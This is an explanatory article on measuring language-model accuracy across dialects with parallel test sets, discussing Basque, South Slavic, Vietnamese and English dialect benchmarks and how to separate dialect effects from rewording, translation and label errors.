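# Testing language models on parallel dialect versions of the same data: natural language inference and commonsense reasoning

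## Dialects, standard languages and the tasks used

A parallel dialect test checks whether a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to process or produce language) is as accurate in a dialect as in the standard form of the same language. Researchers rewrite each test question from the standard form into the dialect, keeping its meaning and correct answer the same, and compare the model's scores on the two versions.

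*Lost in Variation?* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2025) pairs the standard Basque sentence *Zeharo hunkituta gelditu nintzen ezusteko agur honekin* ("I was deeply moved by this unexpected goodbye") with a dialect version, *Asko emoziona nintzen ezusteko agur horregaz*. Both use the auxiliary verb *nintzen* and the same words for "unexpected" and "goodbye". The dialect version uses a Romance loan for "moved" and the ending *-gaz* instead of *-kin* for "with". It also has "that goodbye" instead of "this goodbye", the kind of small change people make when they rewrite sentences by hand. Such pairs test whether a model that can correctly work out what follows from the standard sentence can do the same with the dialect version.

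The *standard variety* of a language is the codified form that schools teach, publishers print and most written text follows. A *dialect* is a regional or social form that differs from the standard in words, grammar, sound or spelling. Which form becomes the standard is largely a matter of historical chance. Basque was standardized recently enough that the date is known.

### Basque and its dialects

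Basque has no known living relative. Its speakers live around the western end of the Pyrenees, in Spain and France, and all of them also speak Spanish or French, as Ensunza Aldamizetxebarria and Unamuno Goiriena (2023) note in *Basque Dialect Classifications*. About a million people speak it, though the exact figure depends on who is counted. Eustat's *Linguistic competence* gives a 2021 census figure of 936,812 speakers aged two and over in the Basque Autonomous Community alone, or 43% of the population there. A 2016 survey covered all the Basque territories but only people aged 16 and over, and its figure was 751,527, as cited by the European Centre for Modern Languages in *Language Trivia*.

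Schooling and publishing in Basque revived in the 1960s, under a dictatorship that had banned the language, and the schools and periodicals needed a common written form. In 1968, Euskaltzaindia, the Basque language academy, held a congress at Arantzazu that set basic norms for spelling, vocabulary, morphology and declension. According to Euskaltzaindia's *A brief history*, the academy completed the work in 1973. The standard is based mainly on the Central dialect. *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) traces that choice to the linguist Koldo Mitxelena, who favored Central Basque because it had the most literary prestige and speakers from all other areas could understand it.

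Most current work follows the division into five dialects by the dialectologist Koldo Zuazo (some papers print the name as Zuazu).

| Dialect | Where people speak it | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Biscay, north-eastern Álava, the Deba valley in Gipuzkoa | Biscayan |
| Central | Most of Gipuzkoa, western Navarre | Guipuzcoan |
| Navarrese | Most of Navarre | |
| Navarrese-Labourdian | Labourd, Lower Navarre, north-western Soule | Navarrese-Lapurdian |
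| Souletin | Most of Soule | Zuberoan |

The division into five dialects is a convention. Louis-Lucien Bonaparte, who made the first full classification, counted eight in 1869, and a 2019 quantitative study found three. Zuazo also drew transition zones between neighbouring dialects for local speech that shares features with both. A label such as "Western" on a test item therefore covers varied local speech, and two people from Biscay may well rewrite the same sentence differently.

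Western Basque matters most for the tests. It lies at the edge of the territory, and dialectologists have long regarded the peripheral dialects as the most distant from the rest. The ending *-gaz* in the goodbye sentence is one of its features. Western Basque also has its own written norm, which appears on some local news sites and in some of the minutes of Biscay's provincial parliament. So a dialect can have a codified form without being the standard language, and dialect text is not always informal.

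### What the models learn from

A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text and few datasets for training or testing models. Basque is low-resource compared with Spanish, which has roughly 600 million speakers. The term also fits dialects, including those of large languages, because published writing is mostly in the standard language. Ljubešić, Galant and colleagues (2024) point out in *DIALECT-COPA*, a set of commonsense questions in three South Slavic dialects, that the web has far less text in these dialects than in the standard languages. The models' training data therefore contains very little text in these dialects, if any.

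Developers have built Basque spell-checkers, translation systems and language models for the standard language. Bengoetxea and colleagues list some dialect sources: local radio and news sites, dictionaries, thousands of video interviews (many without transcripts), and about 188 million words of tweets that mix dialect with slang, standard Basque and other languages. When dialect spelling varies, a model also has fewer examples of each form to learn from. In the Cerkno dialect of Slovenian, for example, speakers may write the word for "water" as *voda*, *uoda* or *woda*.

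This matters because models usually do best on text that resembles their training data. How much accuracy they lose on other text depends on how it differs. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) trained ESIM, a neural network of that period, on five genres of English and tested it on those five and on five new ones. It scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. On an older dataset made up entirely of image captions, the same network scored 60.7%, 26 points below the 86.7% scored by a copy trained on captions.

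Nobody can tell from first principles which of these a change of dialect resembles, so researchers have to measure it. They often have to construct hard test data deliberately, but dialect speakers produce this kind naturally when they type the way they talk.

### Natural language inference

The most common task in these tests is *natural language inference* (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three labels with a single premise, "Yesterday I saw an octopus at the beach."

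| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| I was at the beach yesterday. | Entailment |
| Yesterday I spent the whole day at home. | Contradiction |
| Octopi are my favourite animals. | Neutral |

Random guessing gets a third of the items right, since the three labels are equally common. When Williams and colleagues had five people label each pair, an individual's label matched the majority 88.7% of the time, so a model with accuracy in the high eighties is about as reliable as a single human annotator.

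MultiNLI, the ancestor of the Basque datasets, contains 433,000 pairs of English sentences. The premises come from ten genres, from telephone conversations to travel guides, which were meant to approximate modern *standard* American English. For each premise, a paid worker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) extended the method to other languages in *XNLI*. They collected 7,500 new English pairs, hired translators to put them into 14 languages, and copied the labels across. Translation kept the content the same in every language, which writing new pairs in each language would not have done. But a translator can change the correct label without noticing. In one Chinese item, "upright", which followed from "standing", became "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction.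 Such cases seem to be rare, since two bilingual annotators recovered the original English label for 85% of a sample in English and 83% of a sample in French.

The 15 languages did not include Basque, which Heredia and colleagues added with XNLIeu. They machine-translated the English items and then paid professional translators to correct the output. XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual model from 2019, scored 75.4% on the raw machine translation and 81.1% on the corrected version. Some of the raw errors had reversed a sentence's meaning ("I live off campus" came out as "I don't live off campus"), so a model could interpret the Basque correctly and still get the item wrong. Rewriting test items in a dialect carries the same risk.

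The same team also built a smaller, untranslated test set. They chose 207 premises from recent Basque news, and native speakers wrote three hypotheses for each, making 621 pairs. XLM-RoBERTa large, with the same English training, fell from 81.1% to 73.8% on this harder "native" set. Heredia and colleagues attribute the drop partly to references to Basque culture and partly to a lack of shortcuts. In the translated data, *ez* ("no, not") is several times as frequent in contradictions as in neutral hypotheses, so a model can often guess "contradiction" without reading the premise. The writers of the native set were told to avoid such giveaways.

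Native speakers rewrote the native set to make XNLIvar, the dialect dataset that the goodbye sentence comes from. A dialect score from XNLIvar should therefore be compared with the native score. Comparing it with the higher XNLIeu score would attribute to dialect several points that the model had already lost on standard Basque.

### Causes, effects and everyday stories

In NLI, a model judges how one sentence bears on the truth of another. *Commonsense reasoning* tasks depend more heavily on everyday knowledge that the text leaves out. The best known is the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, or COPA. In one item, the premise is "The movie tickets sold out", and the model must choose the cause from "It was opening day for the movie" and "The movie received poor reviews". To answer, it needs to know that films often draw large crowds on opening day, which neither sentence mentions. In other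 items, the model chooses a result instead, such as whether the liquid in a bottle pours out or freezes when someone tips the bottle.

Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* describes a set of 1,000 such questions, with the correct answer in random position so that guessing yields 50%. The best system in a 2012 competition scored 65.4%, and ten years later the strongest models had passed 99% in English. *XCOPA* (2020) translated the questions into 11 more languages, and the South Slavic versions, standard and dialect, follow its method. The high English scores make COPA useful for dialect work. If a model answers an item correctly in English and in the standard language but misses it in the dialect, a lack of everyday knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

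Another task is to judge whether a five-sentence story is plausible. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) gives an example in which George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on. The story is plausible if the water then gets hot, but implausible if it gets cold or if George fills the glass only after putting it in the microwave.

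### Two kinds of model, and three ways across languages

The tests use two kinds of model. An *encoder model*, such as XLM-RoBERTa or mDeBERTa (2021), turns a text into a list of numbers, from which a small added component picks a label. It cannot do NLI until someone *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on many thousands of labelled pairs. A *generative model*, such as Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 (both 2024), continues a text that the user writes, called the prompt. The prompt may contain only the task (*zero-shot prompting*) or also a few solved examples (*few-shot prompting*).

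A generative model can be tested without writing out an answer. Heredia and colleagues joined each premise and hypothesis with the Basque for "right? Yes", "right? No" or "right? Also", and took whichever of the three texts the model gave the highest probability. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Basque, reached only 53.3% on the native set, about 20 points behind the best encoder. The generative models tested all scored poorly, but they had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how later models would do.

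Fine-tuning an encoder requires labelled data, and the large NLI datasets are in English. Researchers can work around this in three ways, which differ in how they expose the model to dialect text.

| Set-up | Fine-tuning data | Test data | Where the dialect comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model transfer (also zero-shot transfer) | English | Basque | The encoder must get from English to Basque and from standard to dialect |
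| Translate-train | English data, machine-translated into Basque | Basque | The encoder must get from standard Basque to dialect |
| Translate-test | English | Basque items, machine-translated into English | The translation system reads the dialect; the encoder reads only English |

Conneau and colleagues compared early versions of all three approaches in 2018, and translating the test data worked best. Translate-train requires a separate classifier for every language, translate-test requires translating every input, and both depend on the quality of the translation system. The order changed with later, stronger encoders, at least for Basque. On the native Basque set, XLM-RoBERTa large scored 76.4% after translate-train, against 73.8% with English training alone. Heredia and colleagues left out translate-test because most of their Basque items had been translated from English and would have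 been translated back.

Translate-test is the hardest of the three to interpret for dialects. Developers build Basque translation systems for the standard language, so a wrong label on a dialect item may mean that the system mistranslated *horregaz* before the text reached the encoder. The system may also remove the dialect differences, so that the encoder receives the same English sentence it would have received from the standard version. Distinguishing these cases requires reading the translations as well as checking the final accuracy.

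## What holding the content fixed controls for

Using existing dialect text would be cheaper than creating parallel versions, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of dialect. Suppose a researcher picked a few hundred Basque tweets in dialect, paid people to write and label hypotheses for them, and compared a model's score with its score on a standard NLI test. The tweet score would probably be lower, but the two tests would also differ in topic, difficulty, length, label balance, annotators and data origin, so the researcher couldn't tell how much of the drop came from dialect.

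### What else changes with the text

Topic is the easiest difference to see. People tweet about different things than journalists write about, and a model may do worse on tweets because it has less information about their topics. *DialectLLM* (2026), which describes a way to generate the same conversation in nine dialects, lists location, currency and cultural values as cues that could be mistaken for an effect of dialect if they varied too. In a parallel test, both versions of the goodbye sentence have the same content, so topic can't explain a difference in the model's results.

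Questions vary a good deal in difficulty even within one language variety. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) 400 questions in ordinary English about people's email archives. The model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions about causes, but only 80.0% of those that required aggregating information. A model would score lower on a dialect collection with more aggregation questions, whatever the dialect. A parallel test uses the same questions in each variety, so the mix of easy and hard ones stays the same.

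A model can sometimes guess the answer from the length of the hypothesis. In XNLIeu, the Basque test translated from English, neutral hypotheses are the longest on average and entailed ones the shortest, since people often write an entailed hypothesis by dropping words from the premise. In the native Basque set, contradictions are the longest, so a model relying on the same pattern would be misled. Rewriting an item in a dialect usually changes its length very little. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), native speakers or long-term residents rewrote 400 standard Vietnamese items in six regional dialects to create the VialectBench test, and the rewritten text averaged 99% of the original length.

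A parallel version keeps the original labels, so the balance of labels stays the same. This matters because models predict some labels more accurately than others. On XNLIeu, XLM-RoBERTa large had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels) of 87.7 for contradictions and 80.7 for neutral pairs. Both Basque tests are split evenly among the three labels, but pairs built from tweets might not be, and a surplus of neutral pairs would lower the score.

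Holding the content fixed also helps control for annotators' writing habits. In XNLIeu, entailed hypotheses share more words with their premises than other hypotheses do, so word overlap is a clue to entailment. In the native set, whose writers had different instructions, contradictions overlap with their premises about as much as entailments do. A parallel version keeps the original writers' choices but adds one new writer, the speaker who rewrites the item.

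### Translation artefacts

Data origin is the least obvious of the six factors. Translated text tends to keep traces of its source language and of the translator's habits, and linguists call such text *translationese*. A model fine-tuned on translated text can adapt to these traces and score higher on a test that also contains them.

An experiment by Heredia and colleagues gives an idea of the size of this effect. They fine-tuned copies of XLM-RoBERTa base, the smaller version of the large model, on the English MultiNLI data and on machine translations of it into 14 other languages, one language per copy, and tested every copy in Basque. On the raw machine-translated test, the copy trained on Arabic scored 71.2% and the copy trained on English scored 69.0%. On the native test, the Arabic copy scored 61.9% and the English copy scored 65.3%. Arabic is no closer to Basque than English is, so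 the Arabic copy most likely did better on the first test because its training data had also been machine-translated.

Many standard-language tests in smaller languages are translated from English, while dialect tweets are written directly in the language. Comparing results on the two therefore confuses the effect of dialect with the effect of translation. Rewriting a test originally written in Basque into dialect avoids this problem, because both versions come from the same Basque sentences. However, the rewritten sentences may keep traces of the standard ones, and they are probably closer to the standard than what the same speaker would type unprompted. If so, a parallel test underestimates how much everyday dialect writing affects model performance.

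### Splitting a drop of 11.65 points

Bengoetxea and colleagues' scores for XLM-RoBERTa large, fine-tuned on a Basque translation of MultiNLI, show how misleading a non-parallel comparison can be.

| Test set | Variety | Origin of the items | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLIeu | Standard | Translated from English | 83.42% | |
| Native set | Standard | Written in Basque | 75.63% | −7.79 points |
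| XNLIvar, one version per item | Dialect | Native set, rewritten | 71.77% | −3.86 points |

Of the 11.65 points lost between the first and last rows, 7.79, or two-thirds, are lost by the middle row, before dialect is introduced. Heredia and colleagues found nearly the same drop in their own training runs. Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute all 11.65 points to dialect. "Data origin" here covers every difference between the two standard tests, not only translation. Label balance is not one of these differences.

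The remaining 3.86 points are associated with the dialect rewriting. That figure depends on using exactly one dialect version of each item. The full XNLIvar has 894 items because some of the 621 native items have several versions. The model scored 73.21% on the full set, which would make the gap only 2.42 points. These totals imply that the model got about 76% of the 273 extra versions right, so they were easier than the rest, and including them shrinks the measured gap by more than a third.

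The split also assumes that dialect would lower accuracy as much on the translated items as it does on the native ones, but the drop might be smaller. If a model gets many translated contradictions right by spotting the negation *ez*, and the rewriting keeps that word, the model can still guess well in dialect. Bengoetxea and colleagues have since had the roughly 5,000 translated test items rewritten in three dialects as Parallel XNLIvar, so researchers can now test this assumption.

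### Ranking the dialects

XNLIvar pairs each dialect item with its standard source. This makes it possible to test whether dialect lowers accuracy, but not which dialect lowers it most, because the twelve people who adapted the sentences each received about 20, mostly different ones. Only ten sentences went to several people, including two Western and two Central speakers. About two-thirds of the finished items are Central, 27% are Western and 7% are Navarrese.

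The same XLM-RoBERTa large model scored 74.45% on the Central items, 73.75% on the Western and 71.43% on the Navarrese. The low Navarrese score is surprising because those items are the closest to the standard in edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another). There are only 63 Navarrese items, which Bengoetxea and colleagues suggest is why the score is low. But a small sample makes a score uncertain and doesn't explain why it is low. Two more correct answers would have brought the Navarrese score level with Central. All 63 items also come from one adapter's share of the sentences, which may have been hard in standard Basque as well.

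Subtracting each dialect's score from the score on its own standard source sentences would correct for how hard those sentences are, but not for sentences that give the adapter little to change. A short sentence of common words may come out almost the same in every dialect, so an adapter who happens to receive many of these will produce a small gap between the standard and dialect scores.

To rank dialects, researchers need every item in every dialect. VialectBench provides this with six versions of each source item, and Parallel XNLIvar with three. Even then, the translators' choices can affect the ranking. Parallel XNLIvar has one translator per dialect, and the Central translator often changed the word order. Her sentences were further from the standard (24.7 edits on average) than the Western ones (15.6), although the standard is based on Central Basque. A ranking from this dataset would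 therefore partly reflect differences between the three translators. Having two or more translators per dialect would make it possible to separate these from differences between the dialects.

### The missing control: a paraphrase in the standard

Pairing cannot by itself separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewording, because a dialect item is also a reworded item. Rewording alone might lower a score, since the original writer chose words that made the label clear and the person rewriting them may be less exact. With public datasets, a model may also have seen the original item during training, and any new wording would take that advantage away.

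Some of the rewording in XNLIvar has little to do with dialect. Bengoetxea and colleagues classed 18 of 298 Basque adaptations (6%) and 61 of 222 Spanish ones (27%) as plain rewrites. Adapters also changed register and spelling, which further complicates the comparison.

The remedy is a third version of each item: a paraphrase in the standard variety, ideally by the same people and with as much freedom to change things. The gap then splits in two:

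*dialect gap = (original − standard paraphrase) + (standard paraphrase − dialect)*

Only the second bracket is about dialect. If the first is close to zero, the ordinary dialect gap was right all along.

Paraphrasing seems to have a small effect on English NLI, at least in accuracy. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) paraphrased the premise, the hypothesis or both in 1,126 pairs. They had first discarded 52 paraphrases (4%) that changed the correct label, so labels copied onto rewritten text can be wrong. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.6% for RoBERTa, an English encoder from 2019, and from 80.9% to 79.1% for GPT-3 (2020). BERT (2018) improved slightly.

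RoBERTa's accuracy changed little, but its answer changed on 8% of the pairs. Based on the published rates, about 4.6% of all pairs went from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. A dialect study that counts only the answers that went wrong will therefore include some errors that paraphrasing alone would have caused. The difference in accuracy is less affected because it also counts the answers that became right. Answers also changed more often when both sentences had been paraphrased.

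Chen and colleagues ran the control alongside dialect, but on email assistants rather than NLI. GPT-5.4 mini wrote four plain standard-English rewrites of each request, and a rule-based program produced versions in four varieties of English. Another version contained deliberate grammatical errors. GPT-5.6 Terra then answered questions from an email archive (EnronQA) and carried out tasks with software tools (ToolTalk and WorkBench).

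| Version of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score, %) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Four plain rewrites (lowest and highest change) | −0.5 to +0.3 | −9.0 to +1.3 | −2.6 to +4.1 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
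| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

The control works on EnronQA, where plain rewording lowered scores by at most half a point and every dialect lowered them by more than two and a half points. Plain rewording made between 0% and 1.7% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the type of question, compared with between 2.9% and 5.4% for the dialect versions.

The other two columns show why the control is useful. On ToolTalk, making requests more concise in standard English lowered the score by 9.0 points, more than Singapore English did. On WorkBench, three of the four dialects fall within the range of the plain rewrites. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so its figures are rough. Even so, a study without the control might have reported the Singapore and Nigerian losses on ToolTalk as effects of dialect.

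The control is also imperfectly matched. A language model wrote the plain versions, while rules produced the dialect versions with as many dialect features as the rules allowed, which Chen and colleagues call a deliberate worst case. The dialect versions may have changed more of the text than the plain versions did.

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems for a dataset called ReDial. They then added errors to the standard English versions until these were as hard for a model to predict as the AAVE versions. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium (both 2024), still did worse on AAVE than on the equally unpredictable misspelled text, so unfamiliar-looking text does not explain the whole loss in those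 models.

Lin and colleagues also inserted AAVE grammar into the standard problems by rule, and even the heaviest use of these rules lowered performance less than the human rewrites did. They take this as a sign that rules miss much of the dialect, which is plausible. But the human versions also contain ordinary rewording, which the rule-based ones mostly lack. For example, one rewrite replaces "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", a vaguer phrase in any variety of English. If the same speakers had also paraphrased the problems in standard English, we could tell how much of the extra loss was due to dialect.

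*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) makes a similar comparison for attitudes. It tests which traits models associate with a writer, using standard German with about half the words altered as a control. The models were more biased against dialect than against the altered text on every trait except "friendly". This makes it less likely that models treat dialect as mere noise, but the comparison doesn't measure accuracy.

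In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) checked whether the two versions mean the same thing, using a model that scores the similarity of two texts up to a maximum of 1. Rule-based dialect versions scored above 0.98 against their standard originals, higher than translations or text with scrambled characters. AAVE tweets scored 0.92 against their standard rewrites, while unrelated texts scored 0.41. These scores rule out large changes in meaning, but they are weaker evidence that NLI labels still hold, since adding "not" can reverse a label while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged.

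Neither XNLIvar nor VialectBench includes a standard-language paraphrase, but the northern set among VialectBench's six sets of rewrites comes close, because standard written Vietnamese is closely associated with the northern variety. The northern items went through the same rewriting process as the others. Across ten models, the newest of them Gemma 3 (2025), average scores were 0.4 points higher on the northern rewrites than on the originals, but 4.7 and 6.2 points lower on the two hardest Central dialects. Rewriting by hand evidently doesn't always lower scores. The northern writers may have had less to change, though, so the effect of rewording itself could be somewhat larger in the other five sets.

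## How dialect versions are made and checked

A parallel test isolates the effect of dialect only if the two versions of each item mean the same thing and differ in little besides dialect. Researchers can produce the dialect version by asking speakers to rewrite the items, running a program that applies grammatical rules, or prompting a language model. Each method introduces some unwanted changes of its own.

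### Adaptation by speakers

Speakers wrote the dialect versions for the Basque NLI tests, the South Slavic COPA questions and the Vietnamese benchmark.

| Dataset | Standard items | Dialect versions | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLIvar, Basque | 621 | 894 in total | 12 |
| XNLIvar, Spanish | 621 | 666 in total | 6 |
| Parallel XNLIvar | About 5,000 | 3 per item | 1 per dialect |
| DIALECT-COPA | 1,000 per language | 1 per item | 1 per dialect |
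| VialectBench | 400 | 6 per item | Speakers from six regions |

The twelve people who wrote the Basque adaptations for XNLIvar all had expertise in natural language processing and degrees in linguistics, computer science or engineering. This background probably helped them preserve the labels, but Bengoetxea and colleagues acknowledge that laypeople might have adapted the sentences differently.

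The totals suggest that the 20 or so sentences each adapter rewrote were premises and that the hypotheses stayed in standard Basque. The single Navarrese adapter accounts for 63 items, for example, which is 21 premises with three hypotheses each. Twelve people rewriting 20 sentences each could cover the 207 premises and some repeats, but not the 621 hypotheses as well. If only the premises were rewritten, each item pairs a dialect premise with a standard hypothesis. Half of the text is then familiar to the model, but it also has to match words across two varieties.

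The Basque set grew from 621 items to 894, partly because four speakers rewrote the same ten sentences. One adapter also supplied extra versions with *allocutive* verb forms, which mark whether the person addressed is male or female. *Joan da* ("he has gone") becomes *joan duk* when the speaker is talking to a man and *joan dun* to a woman. These forms belong to *hika*, the familiar form of address, and also exist in standard Basque. The allocutive versions make up 57 of the 298 Basque adaptations. Each adaptation has three hypotheses, so these versions account for 171 of the 273 extra items, and most of the growth has more to do with whom the speaker is addressing than with region.

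Adapters were instructed to make the sentences more informal as well as more dialectal, and the Basque instructions included a specific suggestion to use *hika*. In the English translation of the guidelines, the example changes "Everyone, hurry up now, dinner is about to get cold" to "Y'all better hurry up now, supper's fixin' to get cold." *Fixin' to* is a feature of Southern American English, but *better hurry up* is informal in almost any variety. The rewriting therefore changes *register* (the level of formality) along with dialect. A model that gets the rewritten item wrong may have trouble with Western Basque or with casual writing of any kind.

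People tend to write informally in dialect, so XNLIvar may give a fair idea of how well models would work for them. It's less suitable for measuring how much of the drop in performance comes from dialect itself rather than informality. To separate the two, the adapters would also have to write an informal version in standard Basque.

For the Spanish half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) translated the Basque items into Spanish, and the researchers reviewed the translations by hand. Six speakers from Cuba, Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife then rewrote them. Some found it hard to add any dialect features, and the six interpreted the task differently. The adapters from Ecuador and Uruguay mostly changed words and verb tenses and kept the standard spelling, as in *pude* ("I could") for *he podido* ("I have been able to"). Those from Cuba and Spain mostly respelled words to show pronunciation,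 as in *mihma* for *misma* ("same"). Cuban Spanish can also be written with different words and standard spelling, so a difference in scores between Cuba and Ecuador may reflect how a few people decided to write. A few adapters offered more than one spelling of the same sentence, such as *digamo* and *digamoj* for *digamos* ("let's say"), which increased the number of items from 621 to 666.

*XNLIvar* comes from HiTZ, the language technology center at the University of the Basque Country. Its download page includes a file with one version per item. The page also has the English machine translations used for translate-test, so anyone can check how the system translated the dialect sentences.

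For Parallel XNLIvar, three native speakers who had studied translation each rewrote the whole XNLIeu test set in one dialect: Western, Central or Navarrese-Labourdian. The earlier dataset has Navarrese instead of Navarrese-Labourdian, so the two datasets share only two dialects. XNLIeu is a corrected machine translation, and each dialect item takes its label from the original English. The meaning could have shifted during the machine translation, the correction or the dialect rewriting. Bengoetxea and colleagues describe no check that the labels still hold.

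Each DIALECT-COPA translator could see the English original and the closest standard translation. Ljubešić and colleagues intended this to reduce differences that come from translation rather than dialect. Two people translating the same English sentence separately will often choose different words even in the same variety, and seeing the standard version makes that less likely. The standard version may also have influenced the translators to stay closer to its wording.

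None of the three dialects has a fixed spelling, so Ljubešić and colleagues told the translators to write as they would to another speaker of the dialect. The results look quite different from one another:

| English | Cerkno (Slovenian) | Chakavian (Croatian) |
|---|---|---|
| My body cast a shadow over the grass. | Muoje telu je metalu sinca na traua. | Moje tielo je hitalo hlat na travo. |
| The sun was rising. | Sunce je šlu guor. | Sunce je hodilo van. |
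| The grass was cut. | Traua je bla pakuošena. | Trava je bila pokošena. |

Ljubešić and colleagues describe their text as one possible way of writing the Cerkno dialect, and another speaker might spell many words differently. Each dataset follows the speech of a particular place, either the town of Idrija, the town of Žminj or the area around Lebane. They chose these places partly based on whether a translator was available. They suspect that the translator into Torlak, the Serbian dialect, speaks a variety fairly close to standard Serbian, which would make that dataset easier.

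The translators also had to deal with word order, which is looser in dialect writing than in the standard language. Many COPA sentences, such as the one about a person's body casting a shadow over the grass, struck them as artificial, even more so in dialect. South Slavic languages also mark grammatical gender where English often doesn't, so the translators had to decide whether an unspecified person was a man or a woman.

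Following COPA's translation method, the translators of the standard Croatian, Serbian and Macedonian versions answered the English questions themselves before translating them. The Croatian translator disagreed with the official answer once in 1,000 questions, and the other two never did. This shows that the questions are clear to speakers of these languages, but not that the translations kept them clear. Ljubešić and colleagues give no agreement figures for the dialect translators. According to the data record by Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues (2024), the 500 test questions in each dialect are available only on request, to keep them out of future models' training data.

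VialectBench has the most elaborate review process of these datasets. Tran and colleagues took 400 items from four Vietnamese datasets covering NLI, emotion recognition and two forms of question answering. They used a list of dialect words to select sentences where regional speech was likely to differ from the standard. This selection makes the test more sensitive, but it probably exaggerates how much dialect changes an average Vietnamese sentence.

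The speakers rewrote only part of each item. In NLI, they rewrote the hypothesis and left the premise in standard Vietnamese; XNLIvar seems to do the reverse. In question answering based on Wikipedia, they rewrote the question but not the passage that contains the answer. This is realistic because people who type in dialect will often ask about texts in the standard language.

Annotators first had to pass a trial by preserving the meaning of at least 90% of the sentences. Two reviewers checked every rewrite in the main work.

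| Criterion | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 72.1% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Sounds like the dialect | 58.4% | 36.6% | 5.0% |
| Follows the guidelines | 76.2% | 22.3% | 1.5% |

Of the 2,400 rewrites, about 156 failed on meaning and more than 500 passed only in part. Tran and colleagues mention adjudication and call the dataset they tested "finalized", but they don't say whether anyone corrected the flagged rewrites. The tested set still contains 2,400, so the flagged ones can't simply have been dropped. They also don't report how many failures each task had, which matters because a loose paraphrase does more harm in some tasks than in others.

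### When a rewrite changes the answer

All versions of an item share one stored answer. For example, the premise "Yesterday I saw an octopus at the beach" entails "I was at the beach yesterday". If an adapter changes "yesterday" to "the other day" in the premise, the hypothesis no longer follows and the right label becomes neutral. The stored label is still entailment, so a model that correctly answers "neutral" is marked wrong, and the error looks like a failure to understand the dialect.

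Small changes in meaning are easy to miss. One of the Spanish adaptations in XNLIvar replaces *construcción futura* ("future construction") with *nuevos edificios* ("new buildings"), which may already be standing. ReDial, a set of reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), contains a similar case, even though its creators checked the rewrites carefully. The standard version of one logic problem states that "All bears in zoos are not wild" and that some bears are in zoos, then asks whether it must be true that not all bears are wild. The correct answer is yes. In the AAVE version, bears in zoos "ain't considered wild". A bear that nobody considers wild could still be wild, and the problem rules out outside knowledge, so a strict reader could reasonably answer that the conclusion doesn't follow.

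A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter in NLI. Suppose rewriting changes the correct label of a share *p* of the items, and a model gives the correct label with probability *a* in both varieties, with its mistakes split evenly between the other two labels. On the affected items, its score falls from *a* to (1 − *a*)/2, because it now matches the stored label only by mistake. The test then shows a gap even though the model understands both varieties equally well:

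*false gap = p × (a − (1 − a)/2)*

Verma and colleagues discarded 4% of their English paraphrases because the label had changed. With *p* = 4% and *a* = 75%, the false gap is 2.5 points. The measured gap for XLM-RoBERTa large on XNLIvar was 3.86 points, so label errors at that rate could account for more than half of it. Bengoetxea and colleagues don't give the actual rate of label errors in XNLIvar.

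The most direct check would be to have other speakers answer the dialect items without seeing the standard versions or the stored answers. Researchers could then remove items where the speakers' answers differed from the stored ones. This would also measure human accuracy on the dialect version, which Ljubešić and colleagues list as future work for their dialects.

### Adaptation by rules

A program can rewrite thousands of items in seconds and apply the same changes each time. For English, the usual tool is the one described in *Multi-VALUE* (2022). Its rules come from eWAVE, a database in which 87 linguists recorded how common 235 grammatical features are in each of 75 varieties of English.

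Each rule applies to one grammatical structure. The *zero copula* rule removes the form of "to be" from "She is always studying" to produce "She always studying". Adding *habitual be*, which marks a repeated action, gives "She always be studying". To produce a whole dialect, the program goes through that dialect's rules one by one. It applies a feature every time if eWAVE lists it as obligatory, 60% of the time if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. It leaves out features that the dialect lacks.

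The rules are meant to preserve labels, so that researchers can convert an existing benchmark without annotating it again. Speakers of several dialects, including African American, Chicano, Indian and Appalachian English, also validated the output.

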